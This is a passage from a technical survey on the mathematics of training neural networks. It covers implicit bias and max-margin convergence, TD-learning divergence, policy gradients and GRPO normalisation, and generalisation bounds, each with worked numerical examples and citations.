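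Muon has a similar weakness in principle. It takes a running average of the gradients for a matrix of weights, then replaces the average with a matrix that stretches all directions about equally. For a matrix with a single entry, this leaves only the sign, so without the running average Muon would drift to the median in the example, as sign descent does. Muon averages the gradients before it discards sizes, so averaging over more steps brings its resting point closer to the mean. The theorems about the Adam vector field do not cover Muon's matrix step, so they give no estimate of its bias in a real network.

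## Which solution training picks when many fit the data

A network with more weights than examples can often fit its training data in infinitely many ways. These solutions have the same training loss but can give very different outputs on new inputs. The solution a run reaches therefore also depends on factors other than the loss, such as the optimiser and the starting weights. A preference for certain solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss is called an implicit bias.

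### One equation, two unknowns

Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5. If the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is a global minimum. Three runs with small steps end at three different points on it:

| Method | Start | End | Output for the new input (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
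| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 6 |
| Sign descent | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5/3 |

The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its start. From (0, 0), this is the solution of least length. The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so gradient descent never changes the output for it, and the second run still gives 6, as it did at the start. Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount, so from (0, 0) it ends at the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible.

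The same holds for any linear model with squared error. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of them. It reaches the least-length solution only if that part is zero at the start. Wu, Dobriban and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization*, showed that rewriting the model changes this. Weight normalisation stores the weights as a scale g and a direction, and trains the two separately. The model can still compute the same functions, but the perpendicular part of the direction shrinks as g grows. Training ends closer to the least-length solution than plain gradient descent does if g starts small, but it can end further away if g starts large.

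### The widest margin

In linear classification, the starting weights eventually stop affecting which solution training picks. Each label y is 1 or −1, the model predicts the sign of w·x, and the loss on each example is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). The data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Making that w longer brings the loss closer to zero, so the weights grow forever during training, and only their direction affects the predictions.

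In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, which equals the smallest value of y w·x/‖w‖ over the training set. The theorem holds for full-batch gradient descent from any starting point if the learning rate is below 2/K.

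The proof relies on the exponential shape of the loss. An example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−y w·x), so as w grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. The weights end up pointing along a positive combination of those examples, which is what characterises the maximum-margin separator.

The input (1, 2) from above, now with the label 1, shows how this differs from squared error. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be e^(−(w₁ + 2w₂)). Gradient descent from (3, 0) again adds multiples of (1, 2), but now it never stops, so the direction of the weights approaches (1, 2) and the starting point matters less and less. The direction changes very slowly, though. With η = 0.1, the loss after 10 million steps is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the direction is still 21 degrees away from (1, 2). After 10 trillion steps it is 12 degrees away.

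For almost every separable data set, the distance between the weights' direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, improved the rate for the direction to (log t)/√t for the exponential loss by raising the learning rate as the gradient shrinks. They also showed that gradient descent can fail to converge to the maximum-margin direction when the loss decays too slowly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that this convergence still holds at learning rates in the edge-of-stability regime, though this may be special to the logistic loss.

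The slow change in direction can make a classifier more accurate while its loss on new data gets worse. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its loss on images held back from training rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but its error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Their theory for linear models predicts this pattern. As the weights grow, every answer becomes more confident, including the wrong ones, so the loss on a misclassified example grows like log t.

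### Networks with several layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^d for some fixed d. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with d equal to the number of layers. The margin of such a network is the smallest value of q = y f(w; x) over the examples, divided by ‖w‖^d.

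They found a smoothed version of this margin that never falls once the loss is low enough. For gradient flow with the loss L = Σe^(−q), summed over the examples, it is

log(1/L)/‖w‖^d.

This quantity is close to the true margin when the weights are large, because the examples with the smallest q contribute most of L. The proof that it never falls is short, at least for smooth networks. It assumes that L is below 1, which guarantees that the network classifies every example correctly.

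1. No single term e^(−q) exceeds L, so every q is at least log(1/L).
2. Because of the scaling property, −w·∇L equals d times the sum of q e^(−q), which is therefore at least d L log(1/L).
3. The numerator log(1/L) grows at the relative rate ‖∇L‖²/(L log(1/L)). By step 2, this is at least d‖∇L‖²/(−w·∇L).
4. The denominator ‖w‖^d grows at the relative rate d(−w·∇L)/‖w‖². This is no larger than the bound in step 3, because (w·∇L)² is at most ‖w‖²‖∇L‖².

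Once the loss falls below 1, gradient flow has a second Lyapunov function besides the loss, except that this one never decreases.

The guarantee about the end point is weaker than for linear models. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights keep returning to satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin, but it may not be the maximum. In general the direction may not converge, and they constructed a smooth function with the scaling property on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out in 2020 for a broad class of functions that includes ordinary ReLU networks.

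Lyu and Li also measured the margin while training networks on MNIST. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the margin was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012.

### Adam, Muon and attention

Other optimisers favour different margins, each defined by a different measure of the weights' length. In linear models, full-batch Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that, for linear classifiers with several classes, Muon with an exact matrix step maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

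Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended these results to layered networks, again with stationary points of the margin problem in place of maxima. They assumed infinitely small steps, a shrinking learning rate, and weights whose direction converges. The activation functions must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows its square. They also trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon each did well on the margin that the theory associates with it.

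These biases can depend on details that usually seem unimportant. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied Adam with one example per step. Its average v then tracks the squares of the individual gradients, which differ from the square of the full gradient. If the entries of each input all have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2), every weight gets the same v, and Adam no longer rescales the weights relative to one another. Baek and colleagues proved that it then maximises the ordinary margin, as gradient descent does. For other datasets, the margin Adam favours depends on the data. SGD keeps the same bias at every batch size, as does sign descent with enough momentum.

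The small constant ε can also change the final direction of the weights. Muon divides the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε (ε is 10⁻⁷ by default), then applies a polynomial five times to approximate the exact matrix step. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, point out that G shrinks towards zero on separable data. Once ‖G‖ is far smaller than ε, the division gives roughly G/ε, and near zero the polynomial multiplies its input by a constant. Muon then becomes gradient descent with small errors. These errors add up to a finite total while the weights grow without bound, so the final direction is the one gradient descent would give.

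Gronich and Vardi leave out Adam's ε because it is usually negligible during training. That seems fair, since Muon's switch happens only when the gradient is below about 10⁻⁷. But it also means we may learn little about a run of ordinary length from a limit after infinitely many steps. The theorems apply even less directly to language models, because no weights can predict every next token of real text correctly.

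Similar results exist for attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so one token can get the whole share only if its score is infinitely higher than the others. Training can therefore make the weights grow without bound, as in classification.

- *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) shows that a single attention layer can converge to a maximum-margin separator between useful and other tokens, though sometimes only to a locally best one.
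- *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes two phases in a one-layer transformer. Attention first makes the data separable, and then the final linear layer approaches the maximum-margin direction.
- *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a maximum-margin result for a minimal attention model trained with squared error, under extra technical assumptions.

*From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out that proving an optimiser favours a certain kind of solution does not show that it will do better than another optimiser on new data.

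### What finite steps and noise add

Barrett and Dherin, in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), showed that gradient descent with small finite steps closely follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The extra term corrects for the change in the gradient during a step. Gradient flow on L for a time η takes the weights from w to about w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L, where H is the Hessian, whereas a gradient descent step ends at w − η∇L. Adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss adds ½ηH∇L to its gradient, which cancels the ½η²H∇L term over a time η. In the one-weight network from the first section, a step from w = 0 with η = 0.1 ends at 0.8. In the same time, gradient flow reaches 0.63 on the original loss and 0.74 on the modified loss.

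The added term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it has the same value at every solution. It affects which solution training reaches only by changing the path. For the two-weight network with loss r², where r = uv − 1, the modified loss is r²(1 + η(u² + v²)). Flow on this loss shrinks u² − v² by a fraction of about 4η²r² per step, which reproduces the drift towards flatter solutions described earlier. The effect stops once r reaches zero. The modified loss approximates gradient descent reliably only for small steps. With η = 0.5, gradient descent diverges on the one-weight loss, while flow on the modified loss still converges.

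When mini-batch noise keeps the weights moving, training produces a long-run distribution of weights. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, this distribution concentrates where the loss is low. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles for Deep Networks*, argued that when the noise is uneven, the distribution instead concentrates where a different function, which they call a potential, is low. They found that the noise in deep networks is extremely uneven and may affect as few as 1% of the possible directions.

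A small example shows both the different potential and a second effect, circulation. Let L = ½(x² + 3y²), with equally strong noise in x and y and a correlation of ½ between them. When the steps are small, the long-run distribution is a bell curve whose contours are tilted relative to those of L, so points with the same loss are not equally likely. The weights also show a steady net clockwise flow around the minimum, at roughly one turn every 13/η steps, even though the average step from every point still goes down the gradient of L.

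However, the noise vanishes at a solution that fits every example exactly, so the weights can stop there. Chandramoorthy and colleagues also note that a training process generally has infinitely many possible long-run distributions, so the one it settles into may depend on where it starts.

### Does the optimiser choose at all?

Some researchers argue that the architecture mostly determines which solution training picks. Their view, often called the volume hypothesis, is that functions that do well on new data occupy far more of the weight space than other functions that fit the training data. If so, almost any method that fits the training data would find a function that also does well on new data.

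In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) trained networks many times from different random starts and recorded how often each pattern of predictions on a small test set appeared. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce the same pattern. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several architectures and data sets, though optimiser settings caused smaller differences. The researchers could not draw enough random networks to measure the second probability directly, so they approximated it using Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks with random weights.

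For one of the methods in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly guessed all of a network's weights at random until it classified every training example correctly. The resulting networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with SGD. But guessing works only for very small training sets. If a random network had an even chance of classifying each of 32 two-class images correctly, a perfect score would take about 4 billion guesses on average. Results at that scale are weak evidence about training on millions of examples.

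The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 shows why the two views can be hard to tell apart. If both weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and only the draws that satisfy the equation almost exactly are kept, the solutions are centred on (1, 2) and spread along the line with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent from starts drawn from the same normal distribution produces the same distribution of solutions, because it moves each start straight to the nearest point on the line. Agreement between random guessing and gradient descent therefore does not show that the optimiser has no bias towards particular solutions.

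The agreement also depends on how the weights are drawn. If w₁ has twice the spread of w₂, the guessed solutions are centred on (2.5, 1.25), while gradient descent started from weights drawn this way still gives solutions centred on (1, 2). Sign descent gives solutions centred on (5/3, 5/3) in both cases.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared guessed and trained networks of different widths and depths, again with few training examples. Greater width improved the networks trained with SGD but not the guessed ones, so Peleg and Hein attributed the gain to SGD. Greater depth hurt both kinds about equally, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. These results suggest that both SGD and architecture matter, and that their relative influence depends on whether width or depth is varied.

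### Whether a preference is a second objective

An implicit bias amounts to a second objective if training provably picks, from all the solutions, the one that minimises a specific function. For linear models with squared error, that function is the distance from the initial weights. For the logistic loss on separable data, it is the length of the weight vector, subject to y w·x being at least 1 for every example, because the shortest vector that meets this constraint gives the widest margin.

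Such a function need not improve during training. In the run from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the distance from the start only grows, from 0 to 2.24, even though 2.24 is the lowest value that any solution has. The smoothed margin of a layered network, by contrast, never falls once the loss is low enough, but it may end below the highest value possible.

Relative entropy is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. For SGD with a fixed learning rate, the relative entropy between the current distribution of weights and a long-run distribution never increases. But this is true of every process whose next step depends only on its current state by a fixed rule, so it does not show that SGD has any particular preference among solutions.

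For nonlinear networks trained with squared error, there may be no explicit function of the weights that exactly characterises which solution gradient descent picks. Vardi and Shamir (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that none exists even for a single ReLU neuron, though they found one that characterises the solution approximately.

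## Reinforcement learning and adversarial training, where the target moves

The guarantees so far assume that the loss is a fixed function of the weights and that the data come from a fixed source. Some common methods drop this assumption. In adversarial training, each network's loss depends on another network that is also changing. In temporal-difference learning, a network is trained towards targets computed partly from its own predictions. In policy-gradient training, which developers use on language models, the model generates its own training examples, so the data change with the weights.

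### Two players

Adversarial training can produce an image generator. One network generates images, a second learns to tell them from photographs, and whatever lowers one network's loss raises the other's. The simplest case is the function f(x, y) = xy, where one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. At x = y = 0 neither player can gain by changing its own number, so this point is the solution. If both take gradient steps at the same time, the updates are

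x → x − ηy, y → y + ηx.

The players are stepping against the field F = (y, −x). The derivative of its first component with respect to y is 1, and that of its second component with respect to x is −1, so F fails the symmetry test. The squared distance from the solution after a step is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% a step, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as at the start. Infinitely small steps would take them round in a circle. A path that returns to its starting point cannot keep lowering any function, so no choice of metric makes this motion gradient descent. If y responds to the new value of x instead of the old one, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, and for small η the players circle the solution forever.

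*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) splits the field's matrix of derivatives into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the players are jointly descending a single function. If the symmetric part is zero, as for xy, the motion conserves some quantity. Most games have both parts. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this split to correct F by multiplying it by the transposed antisymmetric part and adding the result to F. For xy the added term is (x, y), so stepping against it leads towards the solution. With η = 0.1, the squared distance to the solution then shrinks by 18% a step, whereas plain gradient steps are not guaranteed to get closer.

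### Learning from one's own predictions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a game, to collect rewards. The agent moves from state to state and chooses actions according to a policy, which gives each action a probability. A reward t steps in the future usually counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The value of a state is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

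Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a network to estimate values. After the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the update shifts the estimate v(s) towards r + γv(s′):

w → w + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]∇v(s),

where α is the learning rate. This looks like a gradient step on a squared error, but the target r + γv(s′) also depends on w, and the update leaves that dependence out.

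van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State A has the feature 1 and state B has the feature 2, so with a single weight w the estimated values are w and 2w. A leads to B, and all rewards are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. If training updates only A, each update gives

w → w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w.

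With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 11,000 times its initial value. Each update moves A's estimate towards B's, but it also moves B's estimate twice as far in the same direction. Any update with a single weight passes the symmetry test, and this one is gradient descent on the function −(γ − ½)w², which has its maximum at the correct answer and no minimum.

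The failure requires three ingredients together, and removing any one of them restores convergence in this example:

- **Shared weights.** If each state has its own estimate, updating A leaves B unchanged.
- **Estimated targets.** If the target is the total reward that the agent actually went on to receive, which is zero here, each update shrinks w by 10%.
- **Off-policy data**, meaning that training does not update states as often as the policy visits them. Suppose the agent stays in B with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise the episode ends. An update at A changes w by 0.98αw, and one at B changes it by −0.436αw on average. The agent spends ten steps in B for every visit to A, so the changes add up to −3.38αw and w shrinks. Updating A and B equally often would still make w grow.

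With neural networks, combining just two of these ingredients can still be unsafe, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that any two are safe together. Nota and Thomas point out that the guarantee for on-policy TD requires estimates that are linear in the weights, and that TD can diverge without this. In the linear case, on-policy TD converges to a single point, although its average update is generally not a gradient. The squared distance to that point is a Lyapunov function for the average motion. The error at that point is at most a γ-dependent multiple of the smallest error the features allow.

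Other methods change the update. Residual-gradient methods include the target's dependence on w in the gradient, so they descend a fixed loss, but the *Survey* notes that they converge to a different point. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two main solutions for estimating values from off-policy data. Many programs compute targets from an older copy of the network, but van Hasselt and colleagues note that this only slows the divergence in the two-state example.

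Neural networks seem to diverge less often than the theory allows. van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN, a network that estimates the value of each action, on 57 Atari games. No true value could exceed 100, but with the plain update, the estimates did so in 61% of runs. Estimates often passed a million, but they typically came back down, and in no run did they grow without limit. Larger networks were less stable, although the researchers had expected them to behave more like separate estimates for each state.

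### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let π(y) be the probability that a model with weights w produces the output y, and let R(y) be its reward. Only π depends on w, and ∇π = π∇log π, so

∇E[R] = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y) = E[R∇log π].

A trainer can therefore sample outputs, multiply each ∇log π(y) by its reward, and get an estimate that equals the true gradient on average. The data change with the weights, but the estimate accounts for this, and expected reward is a fixed function of the weights, so the theorems about SGD apply under their usual conditions. Subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the noise, and it leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1.

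Claim 3 even holds in the tabular case, where the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, credit Agarwal and colleagues with proving that exact gradient steps lead to the best policy. Mei and colleagues then showed that the number of steps to get within ε of the best value is at most a constant divided by ε. The constant depends on the problem, however, and Li and colleagues proved that it can be enormous. For any γ above 0.96 and any large enough number of states N, they constructed a problem with at most three actions per state that takes at least

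(c₁/η) · N^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. This is so even though the gradients are exact and all actions start out equally likely.

The states form a chain, and the policy improves slowly at each one until it has learned those before it. If learning one state takes T steps, learning the state two places further along takes on the order of T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places further along take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The policy does reach the optimum eventually, so claim 3 holds but claim 4 fails. Natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward but measures a step by how much the action probabilities change. It needs about 1/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states.

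### A missing discount factor

The gradient of discounted reward multiplies the contribution of the choice at step t by γ^t. Nota and Thomas found that all eight algorithms they examined in a popular software library leave out this factor. They proved that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Two weights are enough to show this. An agent reaches a second state with probability p and then earns a reward of 1 with probability q, where p and q each depend on a separate weight. The discounted return is γpq. If p′ and q′ are the derivatives of p and q, the gradient of the return is (γp′q, γpq′), but the common update is (γp′q, pq′). The two derivatives compared in the symmetry test are then γp′q′ and p′q′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

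The harm in this example is small, because the update multiplies the second component of the gradient by 1/γ, as a different metric would, and small steps still raise the return. The harm is greater in another of their examples, where a single probability p of choosing "left" applies in two successive states. In the first state, left earns 1 and right earns −1. In the second, left earns −2 followed by 100, and right earns 2 followed by −100. With γ = 0, the update uses only immediate rewards. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so p falls towards zero. The total reward then falls towards −99, and the discounted return, which counts only the first reward, falls towards −1. Both are the lowest possible values.

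A discount factor of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at 0.99 and above when tasks are long. They also acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, and call the reason an open question.

### Rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on human feedback with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The usual objective is

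E[R(y)] − βE[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where π_ref is the model before this stage of training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. As long as the reward model and π_ref stay fixed, this is a fixed function of the weights. It is highest when π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)e^(R(y)/β). For example, if two answers start out equally likely, have rewards 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, the better answer ends up with probability 0.88.

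*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. If a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, developers can drop the penalty and maximise expected reward alone.

Many of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of G answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that if GRPO only subtracted the mean, the average update would be (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, so its direction would be unchanged. Liu and colleagues pointed out that each of the two divisions makes the update depart from the true gradient.

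### Dividing by the spread

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers a question correctly with probability p. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO follows ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, proved that small groups also give the gradient of an increasing function of p. Claim 1 therefore holds on average, but for a function other than expected reward.

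If the model can learn to answer every question correctly, doing so maximises both average accuracy and the sum of 2 arcsin √p over questions, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The two can rank updates differently when improving on one question makes the model worse on another. Suppose an update lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4 on one question and raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 on another. Average accuracy falls from 25.5% to 22.5%, but the sum of 2 arcsin √p rises from 1.77 to 1.82. If rewards can take many values, the mean reward no longer determines the standard deviation, and in general the update is not the gradient of any function.

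In practice, groups are often too small to give hard questions all of this extra weight. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect. With p = 0.01 and eight answers, this happens 92% of the time. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated an average chance of 44% across 215,608 mathematics problems. These results apply to a step on fresh answers, but trainers often reuse a batch for several steps and limit how far the probabilities can move, which changes the update further.

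### Dividing by the length

Dividing by length weakens the effect of every token in a long answer. A right answer gets a stronger push if it is short, and a wrong answer gets a weaker penalty if it is long. Without the division by spread, the average update is proportional to

∇E[R/|y|] − p∇E[1/|y|],

where |y| is the length. Since p itself changes with the weights, this is in general the gradient of no function.

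The update can even lower the chance of a right answer. Suppose a model has one adjustable number for each of three possible answers: a right one of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.1, a wrong one of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.8, and a wrong one of 10 tokens with probability 0.1. The penalty per token is 100 times as strong for the short wrong answer as for the long one. A small average step takes probability from the short answer, and a little from the right one, and moves it all to the long wrong answer. The right answer starts to gain only once the short one has become rare.

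### How much the divisions matter

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics questions, its reasoning was about as good as with GRPO, but its wrong answers were much shorter. This suggests that part of the growth in answer length, which developers often take as a sign of better reasoning, comes from the update rule. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length effect is modest in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in a variant called GSPO.

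Dividing by the spread may speed up training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, showed that the curvature of p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), so the division lengthens steps where the curvature is low. Their convergence bound improves if the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over questions and steps. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a simplified model, and questions that do not interfere with one another. Because a gain on one question then never reduces performance on another, the extra weight on hard questions affects only speed, so the theorem does not conflict with the objection of Liu and colleagues. In experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion weights but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion.

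Other results also depend on the setting. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion weights reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs without either division, against 52.6% with both. The gain is about as large as the difference between the two runs, and training lasted only 80 steps. *GDPO* (2026) combined a reward for correct tool use with one for correct format. Without the division by spread, the model never learned the format, while a model trained with standard GRPO got it right 76% of the time.

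The division can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. The division shifted the predicted final probabilities by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion weights ended within 0.01 of the predictions.

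## What can be guaranteed on unseen data

Outside reinforcement learning, the training data usually come from a fixed source. Claim 5 then depends on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between population loss and training loss. Probability theory can bound how large this gap is likely to be, but doing so is difficult because training uses the same examples to choose the weights and to measure the loss.

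### Counting the possible models

Suppose someone picks a model before seeing any data and scores it with a loss between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the n examples are independent draws from the source, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the model's population loss exceeds its average loss on the examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). For 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this probability is at most 1 in 22,000.

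Training picks the model after seeing the data, which makes high scores by luck more likely. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of classifying ten two-class examples correctly. Among 1,000 such models, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%, although each of them will be wrong half the time on new data.

If training chooses from a finite set H of models, fixed in advance, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of their individual chances, |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every model in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

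gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A network stored on a computer has a finite number of possible weight settings. A million weights of 16 bits each allow 2^16,000,000 settings. With 50,000 training images, the resulting bound on the gap between training error and error on unseen data is about 10.5, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. For ten billion such weights and a trillion tokens, the same formula gives about 0.24. This would be informative, but the formula assumes independent examples, and the tokens in a text are not independent.

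### Random labels

Networks can fit random labels, so a better measure than |H| is unlikely to show that they are less flexible than they look. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images. An image classifier with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on this training set, with the same optimiser and settings as before. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels classified 85.8% of the test images correctly.

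The gap was 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. Any guarantee that depends only on the network, the optimiser and the images must hold in both cases, so its bound on the gap cannot be lower than about 0.9. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this rules out the idea that the network can effectively represent only simple functions. If that were so, the gap would be small, and the unavoidable errors on new data would also appear on the training data.

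Two classical measures fail to give useful guarantees for networks that can fit random labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels, so for these networks it is close to its maximum. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way, so it is at least the size of the training set if the network can fit any labelling of that set.

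Penalties such as weight decay do not explain the difference either. In the experiments with true labels, weight decay raised the classifier's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 86.0%. Adding random cropping as well raised it to 89.1%, but the network generalised fairly well without either. Zhang and colleagues also gave random labels to the roughly one million training images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and a larger network still fitted 95.2% of the labels.

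### Giving simple models more weight

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that an older kind of bound explains these results. The bound above treats all models in H alike. One can instead give each model h a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. If model h may fail with probability δP(h), the total chance of failure is still at most δ, and the bound becomes

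gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound now differs between models. A natural choice is to assign a larger P(h) to models that fit in smaller files. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then at most about 0.69C + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples and a file of 10,000 bits, the gap is at most 0.26 with 95% probability. A bound of 0.1 would require a file of about 1,400 bits, or less than 200 bytes, however many weights the network has.

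This bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Anyone who has the images and a network that fits all the labels can recover the labels from the network's outputs. Random labels from ten classes carry 3.3 bits each, so the file needs about 166,000 bits for 50,000 images. The bound is then about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it must be for random labels. With true labels, the network may fit the data using regularities that take far fewer bits to store.

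Wilson also argues that fitting noise while generalising well is not unique to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150 does both if its loss includes a penalty on each term that increases with the term's power. It fits a straight line to data that lie on one and uses the high powers only when the data require them, but it can still fit pure noise exactly.

Wilson reports that a bound of this type limits the error of a network with millions of weights to at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability. Researchers usually have to change the training procedure a great deal to get a network this compressible. The bound explains why a compressible network does well on new data, but not why training finds one. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks are often more compressible after training, and says the reason is an open question.

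### A network that generalises without a good bound

Both bounds above rely on uniform convergence, which means that the training loss is close to the population loss for all models in a set at the same time. After the random-label experiment, many researchers tried to shrink the set to the models that SGD finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that in some cases uniform convergence cannot explain generalization even over this smaller set.

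Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few useful coordinates, which determine its label, and a large number D of coordinates with random noise. The classifier takes one gradient step for each of n training examples. Let its score be positive when it is right, and suppose D = 1,024n. Then:

- On a new example, the useful coordinates contribute 4 to the score and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong about 3 times in 100,000.
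- On a training example, the noise contributes a further 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise.
- If someone reverses the sign of the noise in a training example, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong on every such example.

A training set with its noise reversed is just as likely to be drawn from the source as the original. A uniform bound must hold on almost all training sets for every model that training might produce, so it must cover the classifier trained on the original set when it is tested on the reversed set. The classifier's average error on the reversed set is 1, although its error on the population is nearly 0, so the bound must allow a gap of almost 1 between the two errors.

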